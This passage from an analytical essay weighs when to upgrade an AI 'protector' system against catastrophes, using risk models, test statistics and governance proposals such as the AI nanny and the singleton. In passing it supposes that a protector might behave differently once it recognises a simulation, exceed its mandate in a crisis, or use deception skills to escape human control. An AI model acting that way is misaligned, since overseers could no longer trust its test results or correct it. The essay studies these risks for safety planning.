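| Fourth | 800 years | 1,600 years |
| Sixth | 3,200 years | 6,400 years |

If protection has to last 1,000 years, the first protector should stop after four upgrades and the second after three. The plateau makes little difference over that period.

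It matters much more if protection has no end date. The average time until a catastrophe is one divided by the yearly risk, so an upgrade lengthens that time whenever it cuts the yearly risk by a larger fraction than x. The first protector should then never stop, because each upgrade halves its yearly risk and x is only 1%. The second should stop after six upgrades, because its yearly risk is then less than 2% above the plateau and a seventh would cut it by only 0.8%. If the future is very long, it can therefore be best to keep upgrading until the protector is almost at its ceiling.

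These results assume that the yearly risks stay constant. If the world becomes safer anyway, so that the benefit of the first upgrade shrinks by 1% a year, the benefits only ever add up to 1% and the upgrade never gets ahead. If opponents keep improving, it may get ahead much sooner. The results also assume that each year's risk is independent of the others. If most of the danger comes from one hidden flaw that would appear within a few decades, a protector that has lasted a century probably doesn't have the flaw and has less to gain from an upgrade.

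### Waiting for a safer upgrade

The calculation also assumes that nobody will find a safer way to do the upgrade later. Suppose research lowers the one-off risk of upgrading by 10% a year. When that risk is 1%, waiting a year lowers it by 0.1 percentage points but adds 0.01 points of risk from the delay. Waiting remains worthwhile until the one-off risk has fallen to about 0.1%, which takes 22 years. The total risk from the delay and the upgrade is then about 0.3%, compared with 1% for upgrading immediately.

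*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives this kind of rule for a superintelligence that would end all other risks if it worked. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a deployment risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to deploy is when the deployment risk reaches about 1%. The model also implies that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, people should eventually deploy the system however dangerous it is, because otherwise they would eventually go extinct. That conclusion is weaker for a protector near a plateau, since an upgrade would leave most of the yearly risk in place.

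Binder points out that a government may accept more danger than humanity should, because it also worries about its own survival. If it puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1%, then under the same rule it would deploy once the danger from deployment fell to about 9%. A published safety technique that cut that danger from 20% to 5% could then do harm, because the government would go ahead when everyone else would still be better off if it waited.

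### Counting ordinary deaths

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a much bolder conclusion by including ordinary deaths in the yearly risk. It compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but might have about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. An immediate launch would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

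Bostrom also considers waiting for safety research, and in most of his cases the best delay is at most a few years. The best delay is longest when the research progresses at an intermediate rate, because very fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does say he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He notes that his 2003 work found that when future generations are included, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he judged in his 2014 book that the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI.

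The surgery argument is a fairly weak reason to upgrade a protector that already works. Nearly all of the benefit comes from curing aging, and a separate medical AI might be able to do that while the protector stays as it is.

### What a quiet record proves

All of these calculations need a figure for the yearly risk, and a protector can't get one from its own record. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% after 299 years. A protector would therefore need about 300 years without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1%.

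This is an example of the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. By the same rule, a protector would need 15,000 quiet years to show that its yearly risk was below 0.02%, and 30,000 to show that it was below 0.01%. In practice, it could not learn from experience whether the upgrade in the example had worked.

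Using the upper limit to be cautious can lead to a reckless decision. After 50 quiet years, the rule gives an upper limit of 6% a year. If the protector treats this as its actual risk, the benefits of an upgrade that halves the risk seem to outweigh its drawbacks after four months. If the true risk is 0.02% a year, the benefits take 100 years to outweigh the drawbacks.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends starting from an honest estimate based on everything else that is known. Suppose the protector's other evidence is worth about as much as having seen one catastrophe in 1,000 years. Fifty years without a catastrophe would lower its estimate of the annual risk only from 0.1% to 0.095%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the other evidence, so the protector has to look for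 more of it.

### Near misses, simulated attacks and component tests

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If something like this happens once a decade and one case in 100 leads to nuclear war, the yearly risk is 0.1%, or 0.01% if it is one case in 1,000. Nobody has measured what fraction of such cases would lead to war. Counts of near misses can also rise when protection improves, because better sensors detect more of them, and some threats may produce no near misses.

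Simulated attacks can provide much more data. If a protector faces 10 serious attempts a year and wants a yearly risk of 0.01%, at most one attempt in 100,000 can succeed. By the rule of three, it would have to stop 300,000 simulated attacks in a row to show that it meets this standard. That may be possible for attacks on software, but it is hard to imagine 300,000 realistic rehearsals of a pandemic. The result also applies only to attacks that resemble the simulated ones. KataGo could have passed a very long test against ordinary Go players and still lost to an amateur who knew how to exploit its weakness. A protector might also recognize the simulation and behave differently in a real attack.

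Testing each layer of a defense separately takes less work than testing the whole defense, but it can miss events that disable several layers at once. Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, and tests show that each fails 1% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all three fail together in one attack out of a million. But if a power cut disables all three in one attack out of 1,000, the true failure rate is about 1,000 times higher.

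Finding out whether more intelligence would help may be easier than measuring the total risk. Testers could give the protector ten times as long to think about the same 10,000 simulated attacks. If its failures fell from 100 to 40, it would probably not be near a plateau. If they stayed at 100, the testers could look at what went wrong. A smarter protector would fail too if, for example, the sensors recorded nothing or the interceptors arrived late. This test could still miss a benefit from greater intelligence, because some ideas may not occur to a less capable system however long it thinks.

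Somebody also has to check the protector's conclusions. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people may be unable to tell whether their measures of a system's performance are good if the system is far more capable than they are. If such a protector asked for an upgrade, it might be the only one able to tell whether the upgrade was needed.

### Other ways to get more protection

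A protector that keeps failing for lack of something other than skill can often improve without becoming generally smarter.

| Alternative | Ceiling that it can raise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| More copies or faster thinking | How many alarms the protector can follow up, how many software flaws it can fix, and how soon it can decide | Copies tend to make the same mistakes |
| Narrow tools | How well it can find software flaws, prove that a program is safe or design a vaccine | Threats outside the tools' fields |
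| More sensors and physical means | How much it can learn from its data, how far ahead it can forecast and how fast it can respond | A plot that looks like legitimate work |
| Capability in reserve | How far it can stay ahead of a stronger opponent | Attacks that succeed before it can use the reserve |

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses simulations to compare some of these inputs. Agents make discoveries by testing hypotheses. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If a share r of the hypotheses is useful, each test succeeds with probability

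β + (1 − β)r

With r = 10%, raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the success rate from 19% to 91%. Raising β to a perfect 1 adds only 9 more percentage points. In Luuk's full simulations, that last improvement sped up progress by only 2% to 12%. The time each test took mattered far more. A perfect agent finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but needed 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

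The plateau is partly built into the model, because no agent can do better than always picking the best hypothesis on the list, and none can invent a quicker test. The model also leaves out competition. It still illustrates why a protector that already makes good choices may gain more from faster laboratories than from better judgment.

The case for narrow tools resembles Yudkowsky's argument in *Minimality principle* (2017). He recommends that the first very advanced AI follow the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking, even if another plan involves fewer physical actions that look risky. For example, the AI might normally search for strategies within a single field and need its operators' permission before acting on a plan that draws on every field.

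A reserve can be much safer than a permanent upgrade if it works in time. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a new threat that the present protector would fail to stop 10% of the time, and that the upgraded one would always stop. The present protector's risk of failure is then 0.01% a year, as before. Over 200 years, never upgrading carries a risk of about 2%, and upgrading immediately carries a risk of 1%. A protector that upgrades only when such a threat appears has about an 18% chance of ever needing to, so its risk is about 0.2%. But if half of the threats strike before the reserve is ready, the risk rises to just over 1%, slightly worse than upgrading at the start.

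The reserve could also become a danger itself. Luuk calls it a "disaster waiting to happen" when the means of catastrophe already exist and only a narrow authorization barrier keeps an AI from using them. A reserve that operators can unlock within minutes comes close to that description, but if unlocking takes months, the reserve may come too late to help.

### Proposals for a limited guardian

Goertzel would limit his AI nanny's intelligence, but he describes the limit only loosely, suggesting it might be as far above people as people are above apes. He also calls the nanny's 200-year term somewhat arbitrary. The nanny would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand, and would stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals.

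The nanny would only postpone the most dangerous step, which is handing control to a smarter AI. Suppose a handover today would have a 20% chance of disaster, and research lowers this by the same percentage each year, reaching 1% after 200 years. Suppose also that each year under the nanny carries a 0.05% risk of disaster, and that a successful handover would end this risk. The total risk is then 20% for an immediate handover, about 9% for one after 100 years, 10% after 200 and 14% after 300. Under these assumptions, Goertzel's term is a reasonable choice, but the rise in risk after that counts against the permanent version he considered in 2012.

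Other proposals aim for a safe range of capability. *Bounded AI might be viable* describes a "Goldilocks Zone", in which AI can deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence without the combinations of abilities that would make it catastrophically dangerous. *AI for AI safety* discusses a similar "sweet spot" for using AI to make other AI safer. A guardian fits into such a zone only if the ability it needs is below the level that would make it too dangerous, and nothing guarantees this. To stop a hostile AI, it might need the same skills at hacking, planning and deception that would let it escape human control.

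*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order that a successful guardian might create. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with the power to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a superintelligence that people hardly notice, which enforces a few rules to keep the world secure and leaves everything else alone. Since a singleton has no rival, it doesn't need to keep widening its lead in capability and could in principle stop growing.

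Bostrom warns that with a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket." When a country fails, other countries can overtake it, and some of its people can move away. If a singleton failed, there would be no rival to overtake it and nowhere else to go. A botched upgrade is therefore more likely to be permanent, which is a reason to require a lower one-off risk from upgrading. But a singleton might also be permanently stable, so a cap on its capability that was set too low could last forever.

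Rost examines a more modest arrangement, in which a superintelligence has authority over one field, such as monitoring existential risk. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and must reauthorize it periodically. Rost finds that even if the superintelligence tries to do its job honestly, the arrangement has structural failures on four of the six conditions he uses to judge governments. Better design might fix two of them, the tendency of its authority to expand and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, that people can't follow its reasoning and lack real power over it, come from the gap in ability itself. The break-even formula leaves out this reason to limit a protector's intelligence.

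### Objections to a fixed cap

Capping a protector's intelligence protects nobody if an opponent exceeds the cap. Luuk cites Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that a severely limited AI would leave somebody else's system to set off an intelligence explosion. People could respond by limiting everyone's AI. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said he thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible. If such a treaty worked, a capped protector could stay ahead for much longer, though it would also have less to protect against.

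The cap may also reduce the danger less than it seems to. *Nanny AI* relays an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel seems right that inhibiting the nanny's self-improvement removes one hard problem. But the nanny would still need the right goals from the start, and he says there is no perfect way to specify them.

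Luuk argues that intelligence is the wrong thing to limit, because an AI with enough know-how and control can do great harm without being especially smart. Capping the AI nanny's intelligence, for example, would leave it with all its cameras and robots. Luuk would instead restrict what an AI can do and what it can find out, such as by requiring several people to approve its most important actions. In one set of his simulations, forced delays of this kind cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Such delays would also slow a protector down, and losing even 30 seconds is serious when the threat is a fast-burning missile.

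A cap on a protector's capability also has to account for the possibility that its job will change. Rost describes three ways a protector's authority could grow: legislatures give it more work because it does well, it exceeds its mandate in a crisis and people approve afterward, or nobody can say exactly where its field ends. A protector capable enough to watch laboratories might not be capable enough to manage relations between nuclear powers.

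People could review the cap regularly instead of fixing it for good. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses restraint alongside progress in safety and better evaluation of risk. In such a review, restraint gives researchers time, safety work lowers the one-off risk of the next upgrade, and evaluation shows how much protection the upgrade would add. The reviewers could keep the cap until the harm the upgrade was expected to prevent over the period they care about exceeded the danger of raising the cap, and no cheaper sensor, tool or precaution would give the same protection.
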